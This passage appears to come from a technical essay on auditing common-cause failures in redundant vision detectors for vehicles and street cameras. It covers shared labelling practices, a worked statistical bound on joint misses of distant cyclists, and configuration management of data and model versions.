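Suppose the auditor finds that the carmaker and the operator of the street cameras hired the same labelling company, which had its annotators ignore any figure less than 20 pixels high. The detectors were therefore both trained to treat distant cyclists as background, even though their training images come from different cities. The carmaker can now test directly whether the pair fails on these cyclists. If it collects 600 separate encounters with cyclists of that size and the detectors never both miss one, the joint failure rate for such cyclists is below 0.5%. If these encounters make up 0.4% of inputs, they add at most 0.002 percentage points to the overall joint failure rate. If both detectors miss most of the 600, the carmaker has found a shared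 error and can relabel one dataset under a better rule.

Some histories will be incomplete. A supplier may refuse to name its training data, as the maker of the commercial brain-scan detector did, or may not know where the images used to train a downloaded backbone came from. The auditor should then count the unknown part as shared, and the assessor should give no credit for independence there. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to keep better records, which carmakers can require as a condition of purchase.

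Audits also go out of date. The IET recommends configuration management, which means keeping a controlled record of every version of the data, third-party libraries, open-source code and AI tools, as well as the finished software. With such a record, the auditor can see when a routine update gives both detectors the same new backbone. The two channels would then have a common origin that they lacked when they passed their test, and the carmaker would have to count their joint failures again.
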